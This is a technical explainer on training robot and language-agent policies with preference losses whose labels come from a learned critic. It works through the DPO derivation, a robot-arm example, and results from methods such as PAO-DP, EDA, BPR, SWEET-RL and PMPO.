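# Preference optimization with labels from a learned critic

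## Critics, preferences and the reason to combine them

Preference optimization methods train a model on pairs of behaviors, one labeled better than the other, to make the better one more likely. They became widely known through language models, where people pick the better of two answers. In robotics and other control problems, some researchers have replaced the people with a critic, a neural network that predicts how much reward will follow from an action. A critic label marks one action as better than another, or a single action as good or bad, based on this predicted reward.

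The example throughout is a robot arm that must put a ball on a plate. It receives a reward of 1 when the ball rests on the plate and 0 otherwise.

### What a critic estimates

The *state* is the situation in which the arm has to act. For a camera-guided robot, that means images, an instruction and the positions of its joints. Strictly, a camera gives only an observation of the state, since the gripper may hide the ball, but most of the literature ignores the difference. An *action* is a motor command, or more often a short run of commands. *RLinf-VLA* (Zang, Wei et al., 2025) describes robot policies that output a "chunk" of several commands at once to keep the motion smooth. The *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of action a in state s.

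The agent receives a *reward* at each step, and the *return* is the total reward from a given step onwards. The return is usually discounted, which means that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a number γ just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a success ten steps away is worth 0.90 now and a success a hundred steps away is worth 0.37. The discount also affects how actions are ranked. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a line of five positions with a reward at one end. With γ = 1, a step towards the goal and a step away from it can have the same value, because the agent can still get there eventually. With γ = 0.9, the shorter route has the higher value. Without a discount, the arm could drop the ball and pick it up again without reducing its return, as long as the ball ended up on the plate, so a critic would have no basis for ranking the clean pick-up higher.

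The *Q-value*, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The *state value*, V(s), is the average of the Q-values over the actions the policy might take. The *advantage* of an action is Q minus V. Suppose the gripper is around the ball. A firm squeeze leads to success ten steps later eight times in ten, and a light squeeze does so four times in ten. The Q-values are then about 0.72 and 0.36. If the policy squeezes firmly half the time and lightly the other half, V is 0.54, and the advantages are +0.18 for the firm squeeze and −0.18 for the light one.

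An action's Q-value depends on the policy that takes the remaining steps. The firm squeeze has a Q-value of 0.72 only because this policy goes on to carry the ball properly eight times in ten. If a clumsier policy took over after the same squeeze, the Q-value would be lower.

### How a critic learns from recordings

A recording shows one action in each state and one outcome, so it doesn't directly provide Q-values. The direct way to estimate them is regression on observed returns, which means adding up the reward that followed each recorded moment and training the network to predict that sum. Squeezes that led to a success ten steps later contribute 0.90, failures contribute 0, and the network learns to predict roughly the average for similar situations.

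Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained the critic in *π*0.6* this way for a robot that folds laundry and makes espresso. People labeled each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward, based only on that label, was −1 for every step before the end, with a large penalty for failing. The critic therefore predicts, in effect, how many steps remain until success.

Observed returns are correct on average but noisy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that each return adds up chance events over the whole trajectory. If someone bumps the table and the ball rolls off, every command before the bump gets a lower return, even though none of them caused the fall. The averages also reflect the skill of whoever produced the recordings, who may be less capable than the policy being trained.

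Bootstrapping lets the critic learn before the episode ends. The training target becomes the next reward plus the critic's discounted estimate of the next state's value. This target is less noisy because it includes the randomness of only one step, but it can be biased because the critic's estimate may be wrong. In the common version, which *Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) uses, the critic scores the next state together with an action drawn from the current policy. For the arm, a success first raises the value of letting go over the plate, then the value of the command before that, and so on back to the squeeze.

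Bootstrapping can combine parts of different recordings. Suppose one recording has a good squeeze followed by a careless drop, and another starts with the ball already held and ends with it on the plate. Bootstrapping can credit the squeeze with the second recording's ending, whereas regression on returns would mark it down because of the drop. But bootstrapping also passes errors in value estimates back to earlier states, and the action drawn for the next state may be one that no recording contains. Amin and colleagues accepted that a bootstrapped critic would be better in principle, but used observed returns because they found them simple and reliable.

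Learning entirely from recordings is called offline reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as training on a fixed dataset, collected once, with the new policy not acting until training is over. The paper calls the source of the data the behavior policy. This source may be unknown, and in robotics it is often a mixture of human operators and older policies. Ordinary reinforcement learning constantly needs new trials, which cost money on a real robot and can also be dangerous in applications such as driving. Robotics groups also have large stores of old recordings that they would like to reuse.

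### Where a preference can come from

A preference loss takes a state and two actions, one of them marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known such loss, raises the probability of the preferred action relative to that of the rejected one, and measures the change from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) presents DPO as a way to learn from pairs of answers ranked by people, without a reward model or a critic. Using critic labels reintroduces a critic to rank the pairs.

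DPO is based on the Bradley-Terry model of contests, which assumes that every item has a hidden score and that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. With equal scores, each item has a 50 percent chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that to 73 percent, and a three-point lead to 95 percent. The model treats wins by the lower-scoring item as random. This describes people tolerably well, since someone who sees the same two clips on different days may answer differently, but it suits a trained critic less well because a critic normally returns the same two scores for the same two actions. If it ranks them in the wrong order, it will do so every time, and asking again does not average out the error.

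Such labels originally come from human comparisons. According to *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), people cannot reliably score a single robot trajectory, and experts often struggle to demonstrate a good one, so it is easier to ask which of two trajectories is better. People still get tired and disagree. Someone watching a robot arm catch a ball may favor a graceful approach and miss that the fingers barely caught it.

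A reward model extends people's preferences to behavior they have not seen. In *PREDILECT* (2024), people see two short trajectory segments and choose one or say they are tied. A network then learns a reward function that reproduces their answers. The learned reward also reproduces their mistakes, and it introduces new errors wherever the behavior differs from the segments they compared. *Human-guided Robot Behavior Learning* (2020) identifies two layers of approximation when a learned reward generates the labels, one in the reward and one in the policy.

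A critic fitted to task reward learns from the outcome of each attempt, such as whether the ball reached the plate. A person may still supply that outcome, as in the espresso experiments, but only once per attempt rather than for every action. The reward can leave things out. For example, an arm that knocks over a glass on the way still gets a reward of 1. The critic can also make forecasting errors, which people and reward models mostly avoid because they assess behavior that has already happened. Its value for a firm squeeze depends on how the ball will sit in the fingers, whether the arm will hold it level, and which commands the policy will issue afterward. The critic can misjudge any of these even if it is right about the squeeze itself. Its forecast can also become outdated, because training on the labels changes the policy whose later actions the forecast depends on.

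### Why use a critic's labels at all

One reason to get preference labels from a critic is the number of actions to compare. The robot in the experiments of Amin and colleagues has two six-jointed arms, each with a gripper, and takes commands 50 times a second. That is about 700 numbers a second, and 10,000 commands in a 200-second attempt to make an espresso. People can tell whether the robot made the coffee, but they cannot sensibly compare two versions of a single command. *Preferred-Action-Optimized Diffusion Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2024) gives the labor of collecting preferences as its reason for generating them with a critic.

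A robot also cannot undo an attempt. A language model can answer the same prompt twice, but after a robot drops a ball, nobody can find out what a firmer squeeze at that instant would have done. For this reason, *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does not use preference pairs. Instead, a human operator takes over when the robot is failing, and the method labels the ten steps before the takeover as undesirable.

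*FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this problem with a laborious procedure. The robot moves back to where it was before the mistake. Using a headset that shows the camera image from that moment, the operator rearranges the objects by hand to match it, then demonstrates the correct behavior. This yields a real pair for the state in which both attempts begin. After that the two trajectories diverge and each later state belongs to only one of them, so *FlowPRO* has to construct the missing good actions by drawing a smooth path back to the demonstration. A critic can score any number of candidate actions in the same recorded state without moving the arm.

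However, Xia and colleagues avoided critics, citing unstable training and the difficulty of building value functions that generalize. Wu and colleagues cited the difficulty of training a reliable critic for tasks with a lot of physical contact. On four two-armed tasks, FlowPRO had a higher success rate than four alternatives, including the critic-based recipe from *π*0.6*. When someone has the resources to make pairs by hand, critic labels are not obviously the better choice.

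Labels can be useful even with a good critic because the standard ways to improve a policy directly are awkward for modern robot policies. One way is to use backpropagation to calculate how to change each weight so that the policy's actions score higher. But many robots use diffusion or flow-matching policies, which turn random noise into an action over several passes through a network, and the critic's gradient has to be propagated back through every pass. Park and colleagues describe this as often unstable and computationally demanding. Policy-gradient methods, the other standard approach, need the probability of an action, which is hard to compute for these models. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why robots use these policies despite the difficulty. A conventional policy outputs a single bell curve over actions, so if a robot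 can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the middle of the curve leads into the obstacle. Diffusion and flow-matching policies can represent both routes. For vision-language-action models (VLAs), the large robot policies that map images and an instruction to actions, *Q-VGM* (2026) warns that even some critic-guided methods designed to avoid these problems can become computationally demanding.

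This argument is now weaker. *Simple Flow Gradient* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) did find the direct update fragile. On a simulated tool-hanging task, one step along the critic's gradient that changed the weights by 0.01% halved the success rate. But once Tang and colleagues capped how far the actions could change from one episode to the next, a one-pass policy reached a mean completion score of 0.98 on seven simulated tasks, compared with 0.93 for the best competing method. Sending the gradient through ten passes still gave worse results. A ten-pass policy ended at 0.92 and needed 0.68 million steps to reach a score of 0.8, while a one-pass copy of it ended at 0.94 and needed 0.47 million. Tang and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real robot. A preference loss doesn't entirely avoid the difficulty either, because DPO also needs action probabilities. Wu and colleagues use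 the policy's training error on the action instead. The third reason is therefore mainly efficiency and convenience.

Labels also have the advantage of using only the order of the critic's scores. A common alternative, weighted regression, imitates the recorded actions and gives each a weight that grows exponentially with its Q-value. Zhang and colleagues object that errors in the Q-values directly distort the weights, and that the policy learns only from recorded actions. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, likewise see preference optimization as a natural fit for a learned critic because it needs only relative rankings. If every score is double its correct value, the labels are still correct, but a critic that ranks two actions of similar value in the wrong order will mislabel that pair.

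### The loop

A critic learns from demonstrations and the arm's earlier attempts, including failures, which actions tend to end with the ball on the plate. For a recorded state, Zhang and colleagues draw several candidate actions from a model of the behavior policy, so that the candidates resemble those in the data. They sample one candidate, with odds that favor high critic scores, and compare it with the recorded action. The action the critic scores higher is labeled "preferred". A preference loss then shifts the policy towards the preferred action and away from the other, and the arm behaves differently, perhaps squeezing harder than any operator did. In strictly offline training, the robot does not try the new policy until deployment. Amin and colleagues, who label single actions as good or bad, have the robot try the task with the new policy, add its attempts to the data, and train both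 critic and policy again. Between rounds of attempts, every label depends on the critic's prediction of whether the ball will end up on the plate, which no new attempt has yet tested.

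## How a critic's scores become preference pairs

### From a KL penalty to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from a compromise. The policy should choose actions with high Q-values, but it should also stay close to the behavior policy, because the critic has little evidence about actions that the behavior policy rarely took. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single state it is

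KL(π ‖ π_b) = Σ π(a|s) · log( π(a|s) / π_b(a|s) )

where π is the new policy, π_b is the behavior policy, and the sum runs over all actions. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows without limit as π moves its weight onto actions that π_b almost never takes. The objective is the expected Q-value minus this penalty, with a weight η:

maximize Σ π(a|s) · Q(s,a) − η · KL(π ‖ π_b)

A large η keeps the policy near the data, and a small η lets it follow the critic. The problem has an exact solution:

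π*(a|s) = π_b(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/η) / Z(s)

The best policy multiplies each action's probability under the old policy π_b by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's Q-value, then divides by a normalizer, Z(s), so that the probabilities add up to 1. An action that π_b never takes keeps a probability of zero, however highly the critic scores it. Z(s) is the sum of π_b(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/η) over every possible action, which nobody can compute exactly for a robot with continuous motor commands.

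These exponential factors are the weights in weighted regression. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, working on language models, read the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for Q gives

Q(s,a) = η · log( π*(a|s) / π_b(a|s) ) + η · log Z(s)

The normalizer is still there, but it depends only on the state, so it is the same for every action. The Bradley-Terry model puts the chance that action a₁ beats action a₂ at σ(Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. In the subtraction, the two copies of η · log Z(s) cancel. What remains contains only the probabilities of two actions under two policies. Now replace π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and choose its weights to make the labels as likely as possible. For a preferred action a₊ and a rejected action a₋, the result is the DPO loss:

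loss = −log σ( η · log( π_θ(a₊|s) / π_b(a₊|s) ) − η · log( π_θ(a₋|s) / π_b(a₋|s) ) )

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the cancellation lets DPO work without a reward model. This helps little when a critic already exists. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, DPO's main downside is that it can learn only from preference data, while other methods can use any reward function. Those methods could use a critic's scores directly, so turning the scores into pairs means choosing to accept DPO's limit.

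### Two squeezes, worked through

In the ball example, the firm squeeze has a Q-value of 0.72 and the light one has a Q-value of 0.36. With η = 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues use, the exponential factor for the firm squeeze is 36.6 times the factor for the light one. If the operators used each squeeze half the time, the best policy squeezes firmly 97.3 percent of the time.

Training starts from a copy of the behavior policy, so both probability ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Suppose a few updates raise the probability of the firm squeeze to 80 percent. The first logarithm becomes log(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 and the second becomes log(0.2/0.5) = −0.916. Their difference is 1.386. Multiplying it by η gives 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. Under the best policy, which chooses the firm squeeze with probability 97.3 percent, the loss is 0.529.

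But the loss keeps falling beyond that point, to 0.406 at 99.9 percent and 0.224 at 99.9999 percent. Its minimum would be at 97.3 percent only if the labels were as random as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. For a gap of 0.36, the model predicts that the firm squeeze wins 59 percent of comparisons. If the light squeeze won the other 41 percent, the pushes toward each squeeze would cancel exactly at the best policy. But a critic with fixed weights labels the firm squeeze the winner every time. All Q-values in this task lie between 0 and 1, so the model never predicts a win rate above 73 percent for any pair, while the critic's labels always imply a win rate of 100 percent.

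Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when one action always wins, the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce this only with an infinite gap between the scores. The optimal policy then gives the rejected action zero probability, whatever the weight on the KL penalty, so the penalty no longer keeps the policy near the data. This can happen with human labels because a preference that holds 80 percent of the time can look certain in a dataset with only a few comparisons. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that a separately trained reward model gives some protection, since its scores stay finite in practice. A critic's scores are finite too, but a preference label records only which action scored higher, so the size of the gap is lost.

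In practice, training ends after a set number of updates and most implementations add further terms to the loss, both of which limit how far the policy moves. Label smoothing, which treats each label as having a small chance of being wrong, also gives the loss a finite optimum.

The derivation's second idealization is that the policy can represent any distribution over actions. A neural network shares its weights between actions, so raising one action's probability can change another's. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example with three answers, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first answer and the third. The first usually wins, so training raises θ,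 which lowers the probability of the second answer, the best one. As θ rises from 0 to 0.5, that probability drops from 33 to 19 percent, and the average reward drops from 2.00 to 1.88. This happens even with unlimited labels drawn from the true rewards. The trained policy therefore depends on which pairs are compared as well as on how the critic ranks them.

### PAO-DP, an early example

Zhang and colleagues present their method, PAO-DP (for "preferred-action-optimized diffusion policy"), as the first attempt to combine preference optimization with diffusion models in offline reinforcement learning. It trains three networks side by side. Each round takes 256 recorded steps and does the following:

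1. A diffusion policy, the behavior model, moves a little closer to imitating the recorded actions.
2. The critic gets one update of implicit Q-learning, a method that avoids scoring unrecorded actions while it trains.
3. In each recorded state, the behavior model draws ten candidate actions and the critic scores them.
4. The critic compares the top-scored candidate with the recorded action, and whichever has the higher Q-value becomes the preferred action of the pair.
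5. A second diffusion policy, the one meant for deployment, takes a step on the DPO loss plus an ordinary imitation loss on the recorded action.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues took the top-scored candidate instead of sampling one by its score, because this did well on most tasks. If the behavior model imitates the operator well, the recorded action is in effect an eleventh draw from the same distribution, so the best of the ten candidates outscores it about ten times in eleven. In those pairs, the DPO loss pushes the policy away from what the operator did and towards the top-scored candidate, a consequence they don't discuss.

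The behavior model trains at the same time as the final policy, so the reference policy changes during training, unlike in standard DPO. This also means that the earliest labels come from a critic that has learned very little.

### A likelihood for a diffusion policy

The DPO loss requires the probability of an action, which a diffusion policy doesn't provide. In training, the algorithm adds a known amount of random noise to a recorded action, and the network learns to predict that noise. To produce an action, the policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes the noise the network predicts, taking fifteen steps in PAO-DP. Many paths from noise can end at the same action, and the action's probability is a sum over all of them.

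Zhang and colleagues write the log-probabilities into their loss without spelling out how to compute them. The usual substitute comes from image generation, where it goes by the name Diffusion-DPO. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) explains the reasoning. Diffusion training works on a bound on the log-likelihood, and that bound is made up of errors in predicting the noise. The improvement in this error over the reference model can therefore stand in for the log-ratio:

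log( π_θ(a|s) / π_b(a|s) ) ≈ w · ( error of π_b on a − error of π_θ on a )

Here w is a weight that depends on the amount of noise. In practice, both networks receive the same noisy action and predict the noise that was added, and the loss compares their squared errors. Suppose the reference model has an error of 0.30 on both squeezes, and the policy in training has an error of 0.25 on the firm one and 0.40 on the light one. The policy's improvements over the reference are +0.05 and −0.10, so its improvement on the firm squeeze is 0.15 larger and the loss goes down.

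Strictly, a preference between two generated actions should be based on the full denoising paths that produced them. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) shows how Diffusion-DPO avoids this by using Jensen's inequality to get an upper bound on the full loss. The bound splits into single denoising steps, which can be sampled one at a time during training. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) uses the same kind of substitution for DPO on diffusion language models with up to 100 billion parameters.

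*Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) describes a weakness of this substitute for images. The loss depends only on the lead of the preferred item, so it can fall while the model gets worse at both the preferred and the rejected item. For example, a policy with errors of 0.35 on the firm squeeze and 0.50 on the light one also has a lead of 0.15, but it is worse than the reference at producing either. PAO-DP's imitation loss offers some protection, but it protects the recorded actions, which are mostly the rejected ones by the count above.

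### What PAO-DP achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on D4RL, a public collection of simulated tasks with fixed datasets. Scores run from about 0 for random behavior to about 100 for an expert. The most informative comparison is with a diffusion policy that also uses implicit Q-learning but improves through weighted regression. On Kitchen, where a robot arm completes a series of chores, PAO-DP averaged 67.5 and weighted regression 59.4. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze, the averages were 79.7 and 73.4. The largest gain was on one of the two datasets for the biggest maze, where PAO-DP scored 58.7 and weighted regression 42.3. Both groups of tasks have sparse rewards, so the robot gets no reward until it completes a goal.

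On locomotion, where simulated legged robots run forward and collect reward at every step, PAO-DP averaged 78.5, slightly below weighted regression. It scored higher on the three datasets that contain expert runs, tied on one, and scored lower on the other five. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards produce candidates of clearly different quality, while smooth rewards produce candidates that are nearly as good as each other, but they did not measure these differences. Their explanation would fit with how the labels work, since a pair with almost no difference in value affects the policy about as strongly as any other pair.

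These scores are running averages over the last ten checkpoints, from three training runs per task. When only the best checkpoint is counted, PAO-DP's lead on Kitchen shrinks to 80.6 against 79.2. On a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, PAO-DP leads by 80.6 to 71.3 on the running average, but weighted regression's best checkpoint scores higher, 134.3 against 121.6. In these two task groups, PAO-DP's advantage is mostly steadier training. In the mazes, it leads on both measures.

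The comparison also changes both the loss and the data, since PAO-DP uses a preference loss and learns from newly sampled actions, while weighted regression uses only recorded ones. None of the experiments gives weighted regression the same ten candidates, so they cannot show how much of the gain comes from the pairs. Zhang and colleagues also set the learning rate and label smoothing separately for different datasets, which is hard to do in a truly offline setting, where nobody can try out the policy to see which values work.

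In one ablation, Zhang and colleagues varied which of ten candidates entered the pair, choosing the one with the highest, middle or lowest score. The highest-scored candidate gave the best results on the Kitchen dataset with complete demonstrations. On a large AntMaze dataset, it gave the worst results without label smoothing but did about as well as the other two with strong smoothing. They describe the Kitchen data as relatively free of noise and the maze data as complex and noisy. Using the highest-scored candidate helps when the critic scores it accurately, and the maze result suggests that the critic often failed to do so on that dataset. The lowest-scored candidate can still produce a useful pair because the recorded action is usually better, so the policy learns what to avoid.

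### Keeping the size of the gap

A pair records which action the critic scored higher, but not by how much. The firm squeeze scores 0.36 higher than the light one. Another firm squeeze, with the wrist turned a degree further, might score 0.001 higher than the first. Both comparisons produce the same label and, at the start of training, the same loss. The labels therefore don't change if the critic's scores are on the wrong scale, but a difference well within the critic's margin of error counts as much as one between success and failure.

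Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Behaviors with Q-functions for Efficient Continuous Control*, measured this disadvantage. Their method, EDA, draws 16 candidates from the behavior model and gives each a target share proportional to exp(Q). With only the two squeezes as candidates, the targets would be 59 and 41 percent, the proportions the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The loss is therefore lowest at the best policy, and training doesn't push past it. For comparison, they trained a version that keeps only which candidate scored highest. With two candidates, that version is exactly DPO.

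On nine locomotion datasets, the version with full Q-values generally did better, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates. Chen and colleagues attribute this to greedy selection, because with more candidates, the top-scored one is more likely to be an action unlike those in the data. This comparison is the clearest evidence against reducing a critic's scores to labels, since both versions use the same candidates and the same critic.

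EDA also solves the likelihood problem differently. Chen and colleagues have the network output a single number for each action and compute the predicted noise from that number's slope with respect to the action, whereas an ordinary diffusion policy outputs the predicted noise directly. After training, the number equals the logarithm of the action's probability density plus a constant that is the same for all actions in that state. The constant cancels in the loss, just as Z(s) does. The method depends on the expressive policy, since the same loss did worse than plain imitation on a conventional bell-curve policy.

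EDA averaged 87.3 on locomotion and 72.0 on Kitchen, higher than PAO-DP's 78.5 and 67.5. On the four smaller AntMaze datasets that both papers cover, EDA averaged 84.3 and PAO-DP averaged 87.3. The two papers evaluate their policies differently, so small differences mean little. EDA needed few labels, keeping about 95 percent of its locomotion performance with Q-values for 1 percent of the data.

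Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025), in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same complaint, that DPO loses how much better one action is. They drop the labels and train by regression on the gap. Their method, BPR, draws two actions from the current policy and adjusts the policy until the difference between their log-probabilities matches a target:

log π(a₁|s) − log π(a₂|s) = Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂) + (1/λ) · ( log π_b(a₁|s) − log π_b(a₂|s) )

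BPR reaches this formula by swapping the usual roles of the critic and the behavior model. In PAO-DP, the critic supplies the preference and the behavior model is the reference. In BPR, the behavior model supplies the preference, so the better action is the one more typical of the data, and the reference is a distribution proportional to exp(Q). With λ = 1, the setting for all of BPR's main results, the target is the familiar π_b(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/η) with η = 1. This target gives the two squeezes 59 and 41 percent. The policy now has a definite point at which to stop changing, but the critic's scale matters again, because doubling every Q-value would double the first part of the target.

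Over five training runs, BPR averaged 91.3 on D4RL's locomotion tasks and 82.8 on AntMaze. It was also the best method on several tasks where the policy sees only images, though plain imitation did slightly better on a simulated humanoid. BPR's critic and policy network differ from PAO-DP's, so the loss alone cannot explain its higher scores. How much the critic contributes depends on the task. When Srinivasan and Knottenbelt replaced it with a simpler one that only estimates how well the behavior policy would do, locomotion scores hardly changed, but scores on the two datasets for the largest maze fell from 70.3 and 72.1 to 10.4 and 12.7.

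Much of the later work on diffusion and flow policies uses the critic without any pairs. *DIA* (2026) describes methods that send the critic's gradient back through the policy, methods that adjust sampled actions to raise their critic scores and then retrain the policy to imitate them, and methods that draw candidate actions and favor those with high scores. *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the KL penalty from the start of the derivation and optimizes the diffusion policy against the critic directly. It outperforms its competitors on nearly all the D4RL datasets it covers. The likelihood substitute is also used outside preference learning. According to *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026), some policy-gradient methods for these models use the change in an action's training error to estimate how much its probability has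 changed.

### Ranking a language agent's replies

The reasons for using pairs are stronger with language models, because they provide exact probabilities and DPO is a standard tool for them. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies critic labels to agents that work with a person over several turns, where each action is a whole reply.

Their benchmark, ColBench, has two kinds of task. In the programming task, the agent has to write a Python function of up to 50 lines. It gets a short description that leaves out details such as how to treat unusual inputs, and it can ask about them for up to ten rounds. A second language model plays a human colleague and answers from a reference solution that the agent never sees. Success is measured with ten hidden tests. In the design task, the agent builds a web page and the colleague describes how the page differs from the intended one.

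The outcome is known only at the end of a conversation, so it doesn't show which turn helped. A conversation may fail despite an excellent question in the second round. Multi-turn DPO, the main baseline, takes two conversations about the same task and makes every reply in the more successful one more likely, whether or not that reply helped.

SWEET-RL trains a critic on the same pairs of conversations. The critic scores each turn, and training adjusts the scores so that their total is higher for the better conversation. For programming, the critic is itself a language model, and a turn's score is the DPO log-ratio between the critic and a frozen copy of it, averaged over the tokens (words and word fragments) in the reply. The critic also receives the reference solution, so its scores can reflect whether a question concerns something the final code depends on, which the agent has no way to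 determine.

The second stage needs no new conversations. At each turn, the agent generates 16 replies and the critic ranks them. Zhou and colleagues pick one reply at random from the top eight as preferred and one from the bottom eight as rejected, and train the agent with DPO. This selection is less greedy than PAO-DP's because the critic's top-ranked reply appears in only one in eight pairs on average.

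Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, had a success rate in programming of 22.4 percent without further training, 34.4 percent with multi-turn DPO and 40.4 percent with SWEET-RL. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest commercial models, also scored 40.4 percent. In web design, SWEET-RL's pages were closer to the target than GPT-4o's in 48.2 percent of cases, compared with 42.8 percent for multi-turn DPO. SWEET-RL also helped Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than the one that had produced the recorded conversations, raising its score from 35.0 to 45.6 percent, compared with 41.8 percent for multi-turn DPO.

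Most of the critic's advantage depends on access to the reference solution. When Zhou and colleagues hid the solution, the critic had no more information than the agent, and the 8B agent's success rate on this benchmark fell to 31.2 percent. Multi-turn DPO reached 34.4 percent without a critic, using labels taken directly from outcomes. The advantage therefore carries over only to tasks where a reference solution is available during training. Simulated robotics offers a similar advantage, because a critic can be given the exact position of every object while the policy gets only camera images.

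The form of the critic also mattered. When the critic produced its score through a newly added output layer, a common design, the agent's success rate was 36.2 percent. Zhou and colleagues think the log-ratio works better because it stays close to what the language model learned in pretraining. Without averaging over tokens, the agent's replies became shorter and shorter, and its success rate fell to 3.6 percent. A plain sum of log-ratios changes with the length of a reply as well as its quality, so the rankings probably came to favor short replies, which DPO then trained the agent to produce.

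The critic also needs a fair amount of data before its labels are useful. With 3,000 recorded conversations, SWEET-RL did worse than multi-turn DPO, but it caught up quickly as the dataset grew and ended clearly ahead.

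## Good-or-bad labels on single actions, in theory and on robots

A preference pair needs a second action for the recorded state, usually one that the robot never tried there, while a good-or-bad label needs only one action. In 2024, Abdolmaleki and colleagues at Google DeepMind derived a training objective for such labels, called PMPO after an older algorithm, MPO. RECAP, a method that the robotics company Physical Intelligence published in November 2025, uses similar labels on real robots but gives them to the policy as an input.

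### Three terms and where they come from

In PMPO, the critic scores an action and compares the score with a baseline for the same state, such as the average over several sampled actions. Actions at or above the baseline count as accepted and the rest as rejected. The policy π then maximizes

α · (average of log π(a|s) over accepted actions) − (1 − α) · (average of log π(a|s) over rejected actions) − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

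Training raises the probability of accepted actions, lowers that of rejected ones, and keeps the policy π near the reference policy π_ref. A state can have three accepted actions and one rejected one, or only one labeled action, which DPO cannot use. The KL term reverses the order of the two policies used in the DPO derivation, so it grows large when π assigns low probability to actions that π_ref often takes.

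The objective follows from expectation-maximization, a standard two-step method for fitting models when part of the data is hidden. The goal is to maximize the probability that the policy's action turns out to be good. Let p(good|s,a) be the chance that action a is good in state s. The first step works out how the reference policy's good actions are distributed:

q(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · p(good|s,a) / Z(s)

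The second step trains the policy to imitate q by raising the average of log π(a|s) over actions drawn from q. With yes-or-no labels, this is plain imitation of the accepted actions. It needs no KL term because the average can't rise any further once the policy matches the accepted actions.

This version throws the rejected actions away. To use them, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace p(good|s,a) with 1 − p(bad|s,a), which splits the target in two:

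q(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) − π_ref(a|s) · p(bad|s,a)

Imitating q now means imitating the reference policy minus its bad actions. Imitating the reference policy amounts to minimizing KL(π_ref ‖ π), and subtracting the bad actions gives the term that lowers the probability of rejected actions. Without the KL term, the objective still lowers that probability but doesn't determine what the policy should do instead.

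Suppose the reference policy squeezes the ball firmly half the time and lightly half the time, and the critic rejects every light squeeze. Without the KL term, the objective keeps improving as the log-probability of the light squeeze falls towards minus infinity. If the policy outputs a bell curve, the push on the curve's center grows with its distance from the rejected action, so the policy can accelerate towards commands that nobody has recorded. The derivation sets β to 1 divided by the share of rejected actions, which is 2 here. At that value, the KL term's pull towards the light squeeze exactly cancels the push away from it, leaving only the pull towards the firm one. With β = 4, the policy would still squeeze lightly a third of the time. The exact value of β differs from state to state, but PMPO uses a single constant.

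### PMPO with a learned Q-function

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested PMPO on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that includes a humanoid learning to stand, walk and run. In each state, they sampled four actions from the reference policy and scored them with a Q-function trained alongside the policy. They labeled the two highest-scoring actions as accepted and the other two as rejected. PMPO matched or beat MPO, a form of weighted regression, and it learned well even from rejected actions alone.

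The KL term mattered about as much as the derivation predicts. With rejected actions only, learning worked when β was above 1. The main experiments used 2, which is the exact value when the critic rejects half the actions. With accepted actions only, β made little difference. With both, the best results generally required a β of at least about 0.5. DPO, trained on the best and worst of the four actions, also worked well when the policy chose from a discrete set of commands. On continuous commands, it needed such strong regularization that it learned slowly and ended with worse policies.

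In these experiments the agent kept acting while it trained, so new experience could correct the critic. A second experiment was offline and closer to the robot's situation, with one labeled action per state. It used 140,000 recorded episodes of a simulated arm stacking colored blocks. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a value function on all of them, then labeled each action in the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected by the sign of its advantage. They had no exact probabilities for the KL term, so they estimated the term by imitating all 140,000 episodes.

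Training with imitation alone gave an average reward of 24. Accepted actions alone gave 27, and adding imitation to them gave 26. Rejected actions plus imitation gave 77, and all three terms together gave 93. So on this dataset, most of the gain came from learning from rejected actions. Abdolmaleki and colleagues built the dataset to make the effect strong, with many bad and few good labeled episodes, and they expect a smaller effect in more natural data. The critic's task was also easy, since it labeled only actions it had trained on.

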